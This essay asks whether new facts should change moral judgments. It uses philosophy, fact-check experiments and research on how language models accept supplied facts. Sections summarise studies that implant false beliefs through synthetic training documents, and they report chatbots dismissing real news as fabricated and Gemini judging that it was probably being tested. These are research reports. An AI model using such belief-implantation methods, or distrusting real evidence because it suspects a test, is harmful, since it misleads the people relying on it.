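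Whether a new fact should change a moral judgment depends on the reason for the judgment. Suppose one recruiter objects to undisclosed AI help with application letters because she doesn't like being misled, and her colleague objects because he wants to hire people who can write. A survey showing that employers now expect AI-written letters gives her a reason to reconsider. It gives him almost no reason to, since he already suspected that applicants were using AI, and that was his complaint. He might change his mind if he learned that the job involves no writing. If the survey alone doesn't persuade him, he isn't being stubborn, because he isn't ignoring any evidence that bears on his reason.

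Stevenson's distinction also applies to one person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he treated a moral problem as interpersonal when people disagree and personal when an individual is unsure. This helps with language models because a model answering a question isn't arguing with anyone, but its answers before and after it receives a new fact can still differ in belief, attitude, or both.

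He combined the distinction with a theory of moral language. As Leslie Allan explains it, ethical words convey factual information, but their primary function is to express the speaker's attitude and invite the hearer to share it. One can use the distinction without accepting this theory. For a model, "attitude" can simply mean a stable tendency to favour or oppose something, without assuming that the model feels anything.

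### Desires that survive exposure to the facts

Stevenson explained how an attitude can outlast agreement on the facts, but that doesn't show whether the attitude is reasonable. Richard Brandt proposed a test of this in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Roughly, a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to all the relevant available facts, together with sound logic. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy. It has to consist of "value-free reflection", without influence from moral language, personal prestige, rewards or punishments. He applied the same standard to actions and to whole moral systems.

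A recruiter who dislikes AI-written letters might go through this process by learning in detail how applicants write them, what other employers infer from them, and how people who struggle with written English fare without help. If her objection fades, it depended on not knowing these things or not thinking about them. If she still objects afterward, her objection is rational in Brandt's sense, even if everyone else in her profession has dropped it.

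Brandt also distinguished two grades of rationality that fit the problem of a knowledge cutoff well. An attitude is objectively rational if it is based on all the available and relevant information, and subjectively rational if it is based on the beliefs that the person's own evidence supports. When a model with a 2022 cutoff tells applicants to disclose, its advice may be subjectively rational but not objectively rational.

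An obvious worry about vividness is that an applicant who dwells on the salary, the apartment it would pay for and the relief of being able to stop applying might well stop caring whether the letter is honest. Even if all those facts were true and relevant, it would be odd to conclude that the applicant's concern for honesty had been irrational all along.

Brandt's test is one of the theories philosophers call full-information accounts. Most of them are about a person's own good rather than right and wrong. They say roughly that what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you understood everything about your options, or what that ideally informed version of you would advise. Connie Rosati and David Sobel are the best-known critics of these accounts.

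Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article on the subject, sets out two objections. The first is that a person may not care about what the ideal advisor cares about. For example, the advisor needs empathy to grasp how much it hurts people to have a friend who freely points out their failings. If the person being advised has no empathy, the advisor's wishes may not matter to him, and Rosati thinks that what is good for someone must connect with what that person cares about. The second objection is that the ideal advisor may be impossible. A life of sympathy for others and a life of resolute obtuseness can each be fully appreciated only by a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that he had no settled personality with which to prefer one to the other.

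In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) calls the approach unworkable. A LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author summarises four of his arguments. First, people's outlooks change over time, so each person has many informed selves, who may give conflicting advice. Second, if some lives can only be judged by living them, and living one spoils a person's judgment of the next, the advisor would have to live them one at a time, forgetting each before starting the next. When all the memories came back, the advisor's outlook would differ from the outlook in which any of those lives had made sense. Third, the process might drive the advisor mad. Fourth, an advisor used to near-perfection might decide that the ordinary person was better off dead.

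Much of this depends on how demanding the theory is. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments work only against accounts that require a person to know everything about the options, and that she might accept one that required only what the person can know. gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of the replies to Sobel, similarly says that Sobel's argument assumes the advisor must never make a mistake, and that most of the difficulties are tolerable without that assumption. Brandt's standard of "available" information already demands less than omniscience.

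The objections also do less damage to a method of finding things out than to a definition of someone's good, because a definition has to give the right answer in every case, while a method can be useful even if it fails in strange ones. Crazy88 and the co-author make this argument about a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Finding out whether an objection to AI-written letters depends on a belief about employers doesn't require anyone to compare whole lives.

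Part of Rosati's worry still applies, because new information can change what people care about as well as what they believe. A recruiter who spends a year helping unsuccessful applicants will learn facts about them, and she'll probably also come to care about them more. If she then changes her mind about the letters, it's hard to tell whether the facts or the added concern changed it. The same problem arises when a model is trained further on a large amount of recent text, because the text contains both news and attitudes. Putting a single figure in the prompt doesn't change the trained model, so a change in the answer is easier to trace to the figure, though the figure may still have led the model to draw on something it already knew.

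### Words that describe and evaluate at once

All of this assumes that one can separate the factual part of a judgment from the evaluative part, which isn't so easy with a word like "dishonest". In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage "thick". Whether they apply depends on what the world is like, and applying them usually gives someone a reason to act. "Wrong", "good" and "ought" are thin by comparison. You learn very little about what happened from hearing that an act was wrong, but "treacherous" implies that one person trusted another.

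Hilary Putnam illustrated this point in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) with the word "cruel". A historian can use it to report what a king was like, while a parent who calls a child's teacher very cruel is criticising the teacher and doesn't need to add that this is bad. Putnam rejected the view, held by R. M. Hare and others, that "cruel" combines a description (causes great suffering) with a separate evaluation (and that's bad). He argued that nobody can state the description without already drawing on the evaluation. Surgeons before anaesthetics, for example, caused great suffering but weren't normally being cruel.

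"Dishonest" works in much the same way. Suppose a model used to call it dishonest for an applicant not to mention AI help with a cover letter, and now it doesn't. It may have learned that employers are no longer misled, which is a change of fact. It may still treat the silence as a little dishonest but now give that little weight, which is a change of value. Or it may now use the word more narrowly, so that silence about a writing tool no longer counts, just as nobody calls it dishonest not to mention a spellchecker. There is a case for calling that last change a discovery about what honesty involves, and a case for calling it a relaxation of the standard. The dispute between Putnam and Hare is partly about whether one of these descriptions has to be correct.

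Putnam objected to the idea that every statement is cleanly either factual or evaluative, not to distinguishing facts from values for a particular purpose. For the cover letter, it helps to ask first what the employer will believe after reading it, and then whether the applicant does anything wrong by sending it. "Is it dishonest?" combines the two questions. Rephrasing reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Even "misled" is partly evaluative, since we don't normally say that a flattering photograph misleads people.

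### The cover letter in numbers

A small formula makes the different possibilities easier to compare. Imagine a judge, human or machine, who calls undisclosed AI help wrong when

$$p \times d + e > b$$

Here $p$ is the judge's estimate of the chance that the reader is misled, and $d$ is the weight the judge puts on deception. The weight on doing one's own work is $e$, which counts against the applicant whether or not anyone is misled. The benefit of the help is $b$. The numbers below are invented, and real moral judgment may not work by addition. The formula doesn't describe the judgment of someone who thinks deception is forbidden whatever the benefit.

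Let $d = 10$, $e = 0$ and $b = 5$. A judge who thinks the reader is very likely to be misled, with $p = 0.9$, gets $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. That exceeds 5, so the undisclosed help is wrong. Then the judge learns that employers mostly expect AI help, and $p$ falls to 0.3. The left side is now 3, which is less than 5, and the verdict reverses. The weights haven't moved. In general the verdict changes where

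$$p = \frac{b - e}{d}$$

which in this case is 0.5. The old verdict was the result of a missing fact.

Now let $e = 6$, for a judge who thinks applicants should do their own writing. The left side is 15 at $p = 0.9$ and 9 at $p = 0.3$, and both exceed 5. The formula puts the turning point at $-0.1$, and no probability is that low, so even proof that no employer is ever misled would leave the verdict unchanged. Given this different weight, the judge makes no error in keeping the verdict. Whether anyone should still give a weight of 6 to applicants doing their own writing is a question about moral progress, which can't be settled by finding the value of $p$.

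The third judge has $e = 0$, like the first, but never thinks about the benefit, $b$. This is an omitted consideration. Without $b$, the judge considers the help wrong whenever $p \times d$ is more than zero. At $p = 0.3$, $p \times d$ is 3, so the verdict stays the same. Unlike the judge who values unaided work, this one might agree at once that the benefit matters if someone brought it up.

| Case | Before: $p = 0.9$ | After: $p = 0.3$ | Does the verdict change? |
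|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact ($e = 0$, $b = 5$) | 9 against 5: wrong | 3 against 5: not wrong | Yes |
| Different weight ($e = 6$, $b = 5$) | 15 against 5: wrong | 9 against 5: wrong | No |
| Omitted consideration ($e = 0$, $b$ ignored) | 9 against 0: wrong | 3 against 0: wrong | No |

The three judges give identical verdicts in their "before" answers, so a reader can't tell them apart from those answers alone. Supplying the new fact identifies the judge who lacked it, but distinguishing the other two requires a further question, such as one that mentions the benefit.

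An up-to-date verdict can be just as misleading. A judge with $p = 0.9$, $d = 5$, $e = 0$ and $b = 5$ gets 4.5 and concludes that the undisclosed help is fine. The well-informed judge reaches the same verdict, but this judge has outdated beliefs about employers and cares half as much about deceiving them.

A fixed verdict doesn't prove that the judge has ignored the new fact, either. For the judge who values unaided work, the left side drops from 15 to 9, so the condemnation might be milder, or the verdict might reverse more easily if the benefit grows. Doubling the weight on deception has a similar effect. With $d = 20$, $e = 0$ and $b = 5$, the left side drops from 18 to 6. That is just too high to reverse the verdict, but any $p$ below 0.25 would reverse it. Research that records only "wrong" or "not wrong" would miss these changes.

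A weight may also depend on a factual assumption. If a judge cares that applicants do their own writing because the letter shows how well they write, then $e$ depends on whether employers still read letters that way. The evidence Cui and colleagues collected from Freelancer.com suggests that many have stopped, and the judge ought to lower $e$ on learning of it. That evidence is irrelevant if the judge thinks doing one's own work is worthwhile in itself. Brandt's test amounts to finding every such assumption.

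### Fact-checks that left candidate support unchanged

Experiments show that people's attitudes often stay the same when their beliefs change. These experiments mostly measure support for politicians or immigration policy, and hardly any measure moral judgment in the strict sense. Such support is close enough to moral judgment to be instructive, but it depends partly on party loyalty, which has no obvious counterpart in the formula.

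*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* reports two experiments that Nyhan, Porter and colleagues ran during the 2016 US presidential campaign. For the first, they recruited 1,203 people through the polling company Morning Consult and 2,983 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Some read an article about birdwatching. Others read a news story about Donald Trump's convention speech, which described a country with rising crime. Some versions of the story included a fact-check with FBI figures showing a long-term fall in crime. In two of those versions, Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, disputed the figures, and in one of the two he also suggested that the FBI couldn't be trusted.

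Everyone then rated how crime had changed over the previous ten years on a five-point scale, with higher numbers for a greater increase. In the Morning Consult sample, Trump supporters who saw no fact-check averaged 4.17. Those who saw it averaged 3.31, and adding Manafort's objections raised the average only to about 3.6. So Trump supporters more or less accepted the correction, even though they rated the article with it as less accurate and less fair than the one without it.

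The fact-check changed Trump supporters' opinion of him little, if at all. It lowered their favorability rating on a five-point scale by 0.10 in one sample and 0.21 in the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. The margins of error allow for a real drop of about 0.4, so the effect may not be zero. By comparison, the effect on beliefs about crime was at least 0.86 in both samples.

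The second experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate, so that people would not already have heard the correction and made up their minds. Nyhan and colleagues asked participants to watch the debate, showed them Trump's claim about jobs leaving Michigan and Ohio, and told half of them in a fact-check that unemployment had fallen in both states. Trump supporters who saw the fact-check moved 0.54 points towards the correct answer on a five-point scale, and Clinton supporters moved 0.34. Five days later, the fact-check had no detectable effect on how either group rated Trump or intended to vote, though it had made his supporters slightly less likely to say that he won the debate.

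This may be a failure of reasoning, but it could also be reasonable. Someone can support a candidate for a dozen reasons, and the accuracy of one statement about crime is at most one of them. In the formula, a small change in one term won't reverse a verdict that the other terms already settle by a wide margin. The experiments can't show whether voters weighed the correction and found it minor or never connected it with the candidate.

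Coppock (2023) reports the same pattern in experiments from the 2020 campaign. Fact-checks lowered false beliefs by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, and about two-thirds of that effect remained after a week and half after more than two weeks. Their effects on attitudes towards politicians and political organizations were very small.

Attitudes can also fail to return to where they started. Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, found in three experiments that negative political information kept shaping people's attitudes after a correction discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson and Stohler (2018), in *Misinformation Marketplace*, stress that these effects can linger even when people no longer believe the false claim.

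Thorson's results suggest that an echo can arise automatically or through deliberation. An automatic echo might be a bad feeling about a politician that remains after someone stops believing the story that caused it. A deliberate one might come from reasoning that something must be wrong with a person who attracts such stories. The formula cannot represent the automatic kind, because it assumes that the judge works out the verdict afresh from the current value of $p$. If $p$ goes up and comes back down, the verdict should end where it began, but the attitudes of Thorson's participants still reflected what they had earlier believed.

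### Correcting the number of immigrants

Support for a candidate depends on many things, so correcting a fact might have more effect when the fact seems central to an attitude. Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants there are. John Sides describes an early study he did with Jack Citrin in an article for Good Authority. The average guess was 28% of the US population, when the true figure was 12%. People who guess higher also tend to view immigration less favourably. If the exaggerated number causes the hostility, correcting the number should reduce the hostility.

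Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested this in seven survey experiments over 11 years. They usually asked a random part of the sample whether they had heard that, according to the Census Bureau, about 12 in every 100 people in the US are immigrants. Some people had to give their own estimate first, to make the correction plainer. In one of the experiments, estimates fell by 6 points among people who saw the figure and by 11 among those whose guess it explicitly corrected. Attitudes to immigration didn't consistently change as a result.

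The results vary enough between experiments that relying on any one of them would be risky. A 2016 working version by Hopkins, Sides and Citrin covers four of the experiments and measures attitudes on a scale from 1 (increase immigration a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot). In 2006, people who received the correct figure were more restrictive than those who only guessed, scoring 3.74 compared with 3.51. In 2008, those who received it were less restrictive, scoring 3.53 compared with 3.83. Two parallel experiments in 2010 found increases of 0.23 and 0.04. When the researchers combined those two, the difference was 0.10, well within what chance could produce.

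The correction did no more for people whose guesses were further off. Telling people the share of immigrants in their own ZIP code didn't help either.

Their explanation reverses the assumed order of belief and attitude. People may come to dislike immigration for other reasons and then, when a pollster asks, give a high estimate that matches how they feel. The false belief would then result from the attitude, so correcting it would not remove any of the attitude's support. This differs from having a large $e$. The person appears to have a factual reason and may state it sincerely, but the judgment never depended on it. A model could likewise give an employer's expectations as its reason for calling a letter dishonest, even though it would reach the same verdict without them.

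### Information that did change attitudes

According to the overview in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, studies in this literature usually find a muted effect, but not always. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Towards Immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal suspected that earlier experiments had corrected the wrong fact. Research on which immigrants Americans prefer suggested that people care whether immigrants have jobs, speak English and are in the country legally, while the size of the immigrant group might matter much less.

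Researchers asked 1,193 Americans to estimate five statistics: what share of the population immigrants make up, what share is undocumented, and how many immigrants are unemployed, are in prison, or can't speak English. Half of the participants then saw the correct figure beside each of their guesses. Someone who had overestimated unemployment, for instance, learned that the rate was around 6%. A second experiment, on Mechanical Turk, used the same design and followed up with participants four weeks later.

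The five figures improved people's attitudes towards legal immigrants, and the effects were still present a month later. Most of the change came from Republicans and others who started with more negative views. This is some evidence against the idea that people resist whatever conflicts with their politics, although people who were already favourable had less room to move. Grigorieff and colleagues also analysed a large experiment across several countries, in which telling people only the size of the immigrant population did not change their views on policy.

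Stevenson's remark about relevance fits these results. If someone objects that immigrants commit crimes or don't work, facts about crime and work are relevant to the objection, but the number of immigrants isn't. The design can't show which of the five figures mattered, because everyone in the treatment group saw all of them. One figure may have produced nearly all of the effect, or the effect may have come from people learning they were wrong five times in a row.

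*Immigration is difficult* supports another route. It found that many people across political and demographic groups know little about how the US immigration process works. Explaining how difficult the process is showed more promise for changing policy preferences than disputing people's settled beliefs about the number of immigrants or their effects. Many people in such a study probably had no firm opinion about the process. The explanation supplies a missing fact to someone who had assumed that anyone willing to wait in line can immigrate legally, but for someone who had never thought about the process, it may add a consideration they had omitted.

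## Whether a model accepts and uses the facts it is given

A new fact can change a model's judgment only if the model treats the fact as true and reasons from it. Suppose someone pastes Gallup's figures on AI use above the question about the cover letter. The model might repeat the figures but then reason as if hardly anyone used AI, or it might dismiss them as made up. Either way, its verdict would stay the same, and an observer could easily mistake this for an outdated value. How well a model uses a fact depends a good deal on how the fact is supplied.

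### Facts in a prompt or search result

A fact in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training. If the prompt updates an older fact, the weights still hold the older one. The model can draw on either during the conversation, but only the older one is left in the next conversation.

Experiments disagree widely about whether models favour the text they are given or what they learned in training. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced only a name in a passage, and models kept to the answer from their training 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported the new answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which compares several of these experiments, attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, although the later experiment also used newer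 models. The amount of evidence matters too. When given 50 to 100 passages, models relied on memory less than 3.6% of the time.

Models can also follow supplied text too readily. The same paper cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that require remembered knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible text that conflicted with that knowledge.

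Whether a model accepts a fact it is given may depend partly on a general tendency to rely on the prompt or on memory, and not only on the fact itself. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found that shifting a model's internal state one way along a single direction makes it answer from the prompt, and shifting it the other way makes it answer from memory. They found this direction using simple factual conflicts, but shifting models towards the prompt also made them rely more on retrieved documents and on rules in the prompt, across four model families.

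### Targeted edits

A targeted edit changes a small part of the weights so that the model gives a new answer in every conversation. It works on facts with a simple form, such as "the capital of France is Paris". To change "Paris" to "Rome", a method called AlphaEdit adjusts a weight matrix so that the internal state the model produces on reading "France" leads to "Rome". The edit does not target the many other things the model has learned that depend on Paris being the capital.

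Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can reason from facts changed by such edits. After a long series of AlphaEdit changes, Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer to 69% of direct questions but to only 9% of questions that required some reasoning from the new fact, such as asking for the relation in reverse. Most other methods that change the weights did worse, and all their scores fell to nearly zero as the edits accumulated. A simple alternative, which keeps the new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, beat all the weight-editing methods. On a small reasoning model, it scored 45% on the indirect questions, compared with 8% for AlphaEdit. Edited reasoning models often returned to the old fact during their reasoning.

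Ren and colleagues think edits do damage because some directions in a model's internal state normally carry very weak signals. If an edit shifts the state by $c_k$ along direction $k$, the relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical size of the signal in that direction over $n$ sample inputs. A shift of 0.01 is negligible where the typical size is 1, since $R_k$ is then 0.01. Where the typical size is 0.001, the same shift is ten times the normal signal. They present this as a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

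Even the reported successes may be partly misleading. An edit that makes "English" the answer to a question shouldn't also make it the answer to the negated question. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested negated questions and concluded that most of the apparent gains came from shortcuts. Targeted edits are also a poor fit for the cover letter case, because a change in what employers infer from a letter isn't a fact with one subject and one object. When Ren and colleagues tried edits that described whole events, most methods did poorly after one edit and failed almost completely after many.

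### Further training on documents

A developer can also continue training the model on text that contains the new fact. This changes the weights too, but the developer doesn't choose in advance which ones. This method is closer to how the model learned its older facts.

Training a model only on a news item doesn't teach it to use the news well. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) presents 75 invented but plausible news items, each with five questions about its consequences. One item reports that mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion or more parameters answered well when the news was in the prompt, but poorly after training on the news alone. The gap shrank when the model wrote its own questions and answers about the news and then trained on those,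 and it nearly closed for mathematics and coding in the larger models.

But if the training text put the news item before those questions and answers, the model learned almost nothing. Park and colleagues suggest that the model could predict each answer from the news item a few lines above, so training did little to store the fact in the weights. Ordinary articles often report a fact at the top and discuss it afterwards, so the same problem may make it harder for models to learn from real news.

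### Testing how deeply a model accepts a fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared prompting, targeted edits and document training as ways to introduce the same 24 false claims, which fell into four classes of plausibility. They measured belief depth, which is how far a newly introduced claim behaves like a fact learned in pretraining. "Belief" here refers to a model's behaviour and internal states, whether or not the model has beliefs in the human sense.

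| Class | Example of a false fact | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Training data about one event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
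| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each fact, the researchers had several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They introduced the facts one at a time into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For targeted editing, they broke each description into single-sentence claims and applied AlphaEdit. For document training, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. The researchers trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

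To test related reasoning, the researchers gave the model tasks that involved the false fact without asking about it directly. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The prompted and document-trained models mostly reasoned from the false fact, though less so in practical tasks when the fact was egregiously false. The edited model often applied one consequence of the fact but not the others.

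Document training held up better than prompting when the model was challenged about a false fact. In one test, the instructions told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. The prompted model often abandoned the false fact. The document-trained model usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent, citing details from the invented background. Document training was weaker for egregiously false facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. More reasoning didn't help either. A document-trained Qwen model given up to about 1,200 tokens to reason rarely changed its position along the way.

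To look inside the model, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state $h$ after a statement and estimates the chance that the model represents the statement as true:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ were fitted on general-knowledge questions with known answers. Both prompting and document training usually made the probe classify the false fact as true and the real fact as false, except when the false fact was egregious.

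A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, flagged most of the falsehoods. It missed all the after-cutoff facts and three of the five before-cutoff facts that came from document training. This test used a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The probe may have been detecting words that express surprise, which are more common in the synthetic documents than in normal web text, so its results don't prove that the model disbelieves the facts it flagged.

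Swapping the people and institutions in the documents for more or less credible ones also made no difference to how strongly document training made the model believe the facts in them. When every document opened with a notice that it was false and meant to mislead a language model, the model's belief in the more plausible facts hardly fell, although the original model recognised the notices when asked about them. So a developer who trains a model on recent web pages may teach it false rumours about as effectively as real news, even if some of the pages carry a warning.

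Slocum and colleagues studied only isolated facts, and they list "normative beliefs" among the things future work might need to implant. Their results therefore don't show that document training could change how a model weighs deception against convenience.

### Real news

Almost all of these facts were false, so it was right for a model to give one up under challenge. For example, a model should drop a prompt's claim that cakes bake at 450°F after four rounds of good objections. Giving up real news would be a mistake, and an opponent would have to invent the contradicting claims. The study doesn't show how often models abandon true facts from a prompt. Repeating the debates with real events from after the cutoff, and a second model arguing that they never happened, would help answer that.

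In the after-cutoff class, which looks closest to news, the researchers took surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and tried to implant the false claim that they hadn't happened. Real news requires the opposite, because the model has to accept that the surprising event did happen. The original model found many of the false claims plausible before anyone tried to implant them. It also declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions on them because they concerned events after its cutoff, and the scores exclude those refusals.

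Some models have trouble accepting the facts they are given, even when the evidence is genuine. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. The model had training data only through 2024 and no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025). When Karpathy showed it news articles and images, Gemini called them fabricated and listed supposed "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025). Once Karpathy turned on the search tool, Gemini accepted the date and apologised.

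Articles pasted by a user are weaker evidence than search results, since users do sometimes try to trick chatbots. Gemini's suspicion wasn't absurd in principle, but it was wrong, and the model had no way to check. Search provides a way to check but doesn't always remove the suspicion. The forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes questions put to Gemini 3 Pro with search on. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth as the head of the US Department of War, but its visible reasoning treated the 2026 search results as satire or an alternate reality. For another question, it concluded that the results were "almost certainly simulated" and that it was probably being tested.

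The post's author says that Gemini nearly always reaches a reasonable answer anyway. Treating the news as hypothetical does little harm when the question is who holds an office, but it could matter more for the cover letter. A model that regards the current hiring market as fictional might describe it accurately and then give advice for the world it takes to be real. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the visible reasoning is a summary that may leave out what produced the answer.

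### The capture of Maduro

On January 3, 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Wired asked several chatbots about it within hours and published the results as *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen", and suggested that the user had confused real events with misleading descriptions online. Perplexity also denied the capture and blamed misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

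Claude also began by answering that no such thing had happened as of its cutoff in January 2025. It then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events correctly, which shows that the news was available to any chatbot that searched for it.

Wired attributed the failures to knowledge cutoffs. The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this explanation. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the old training data alone can't explain the denial. The fault is more likely in the routing, the automatic decision about whether a question needs a search. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged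 the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it.

A routing system that relies on the model's own knowledge can fail to search for events that happened after the training data ends, because nothing in that data shows that they happened. The more confident the model is that Maduro is still president, the less likely it is to search. The cover letter question is even less likely to trigger a search, because nothing in it refers to a recent event. A model could give the 2022 answer without using an available search tool.

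### Attributing a fact to the prompt

When a model follows a supplied fact, it usually makes clear where the fact came from. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked questions that depended on them. When the unmodified model followed a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. This attribution was hardest to remove for facts dated after the cutoff. The researchers attribute this to the model's lack of its own knowledge about these events, which leads it to cite what it has just read.

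Sutradhar and Roger count this as a failure because they want a model to assert the fact as its own knowledge, but attribution often helps someone asking about a cover letter. If the model writes "According to the survey you pasted, most employers expect AI help", the applicant can see what the advice is based on. It would also be worrying if a model presented any claim in its prompt as something it already knew. However, a model may cite the survey in one paragraph and give its verdict in the next without using it, so counting how often it names its source can't show whether it used the fact.

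### Forecasts before and after the news

A model can accept a fact and still change its estimate by the wrong amount. Forecasting provides a way to measure this. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) matched news articles with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. When a forecaster left a substantial comment on a question, the researchers searched for articles from the preceding week and kept the one closest in meaning to the comment, which gave 1,613 pairs of questions and articles.

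Each model answered twice. The first prompt gave the question and the date on which it was posted. The second gave the date of the news item and the news itself. Both times the model rated the event's likelihood from 1 to 10, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the change in the model's estimate, $\Delta p = p_t - p_0$, with the change in the human forecast over the same period, $\Delta h$. The share of cases in which the two moved in the same direction is

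$$\text{MDA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\operatorname{sign}(\Delta p_i) = \operatorname{sign}(\Delta h_i)\right]$$

where no change counts as a direction of its own.

The six models Yuan and colleagues tested, all open and with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, matched the direction of the human forecast between 22% and 35% of the time. Picking "up", "down" or "no change" at random would match about 33% of the time. These results are worse than the researchers' conclusion suggests, which is that models often get the direction right but move too little. The coarse scale partly explains the low match rate. The human forecast can shift by a fraction of a point, and the researchers counted even the smallest shift, while a model that gives a 6 before and after the news counts as not having moved. When the researchers asked only which way the news should move the forecast, the best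 model agreed with the human forecasters 49% of the time.

It's also hard to say how far the models should have moved. The human forecasters had seen everything published between the two dates, but the model saw a single news item, so a smaller shift might be reasonable. Yuan and colleagues checked this by giving three of the models all the collected news in order. Agreement on direction fell for the two larger ones, from 35% to 32% and from 34% to 30%, so missing news doesn't explain the whole gap. They also rescaled the human forecasts so that 50% stayed at 0.5 but 100% became about 0.73, which makes the sizes of the shifts harder to compare. The models are very small by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not hold for current assistants.

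In another forecasting study, *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), models with access to news often made the opposite error, giving too much weight to the latest headlines and to rumours. One model switched from a correct forecast to a wrong one after reading headlines suggesting that tariffs were likely to rise to 150%.

Either error can distort a moral judgment without any change in values. The judge who cares only about deception calls undisclosed AI help wrong whenever the chance of misleading the employer is above 0.5. Suppose the evidence about employers justifies lowering that chance from 0.9 to 0.3, but a model with the same values as this judge lowers it only to 0.7. The model still calls the letter dishonest because 0.7 is above 0.5. Although it has accepted the evidence, it reaches the same verdict as a judge who thinks applicants should do their own writing.

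## Recognising a revision without fully applying it

A model can accept a new fact, understand roughly what it changes, and still give an answer that is only partly up to date. Suppose someone pastes Anthropic's revised hiring policy into the prompt and asks what applicants may do. The model correctly answers that Anthropic now allows AI help with applications, but leaves out that the policy also asks applicants to write the first draft themselves. It has recognised the revision but not fully incorporated it, which would mean carrying the change through to everything in the answer that depends on it.

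Medicine is a good place to measure this because a new edition of a clinical guideline shows what has changed more exactly than an opinion poll does. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents ChronoEvo, a test containing 1,709 such changes.

### How ChronoEvo works

The researchers started from a collection of guidelines in successive versions. GPT-5 picked out the pairs in which the later document revised the earlier one, and the researchers had the full text of both documents for 379 of these pairs. GPT-5 then extracted 1,849 changed recommendations and checked each one against both documents in a separate pass, which left 1,709. These fall into 12 types, the most common being additions (541 cases), where the old guideline had no such recommendation. Only 73 are replacements, where different advice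 on the same matter takes the place of the old.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered every case under three conditions. With no guideline, it received only the clinical topic and had to give the current recommendation. With the old guideline only, it also received the earlier recommendation and its year. In the third condition, it received the earlier recommendation and a passage from the updated guideline, with an instruction to update the recommendation accordingly. The main results all come from this third condition, which the researchers repeated with 13 other models.

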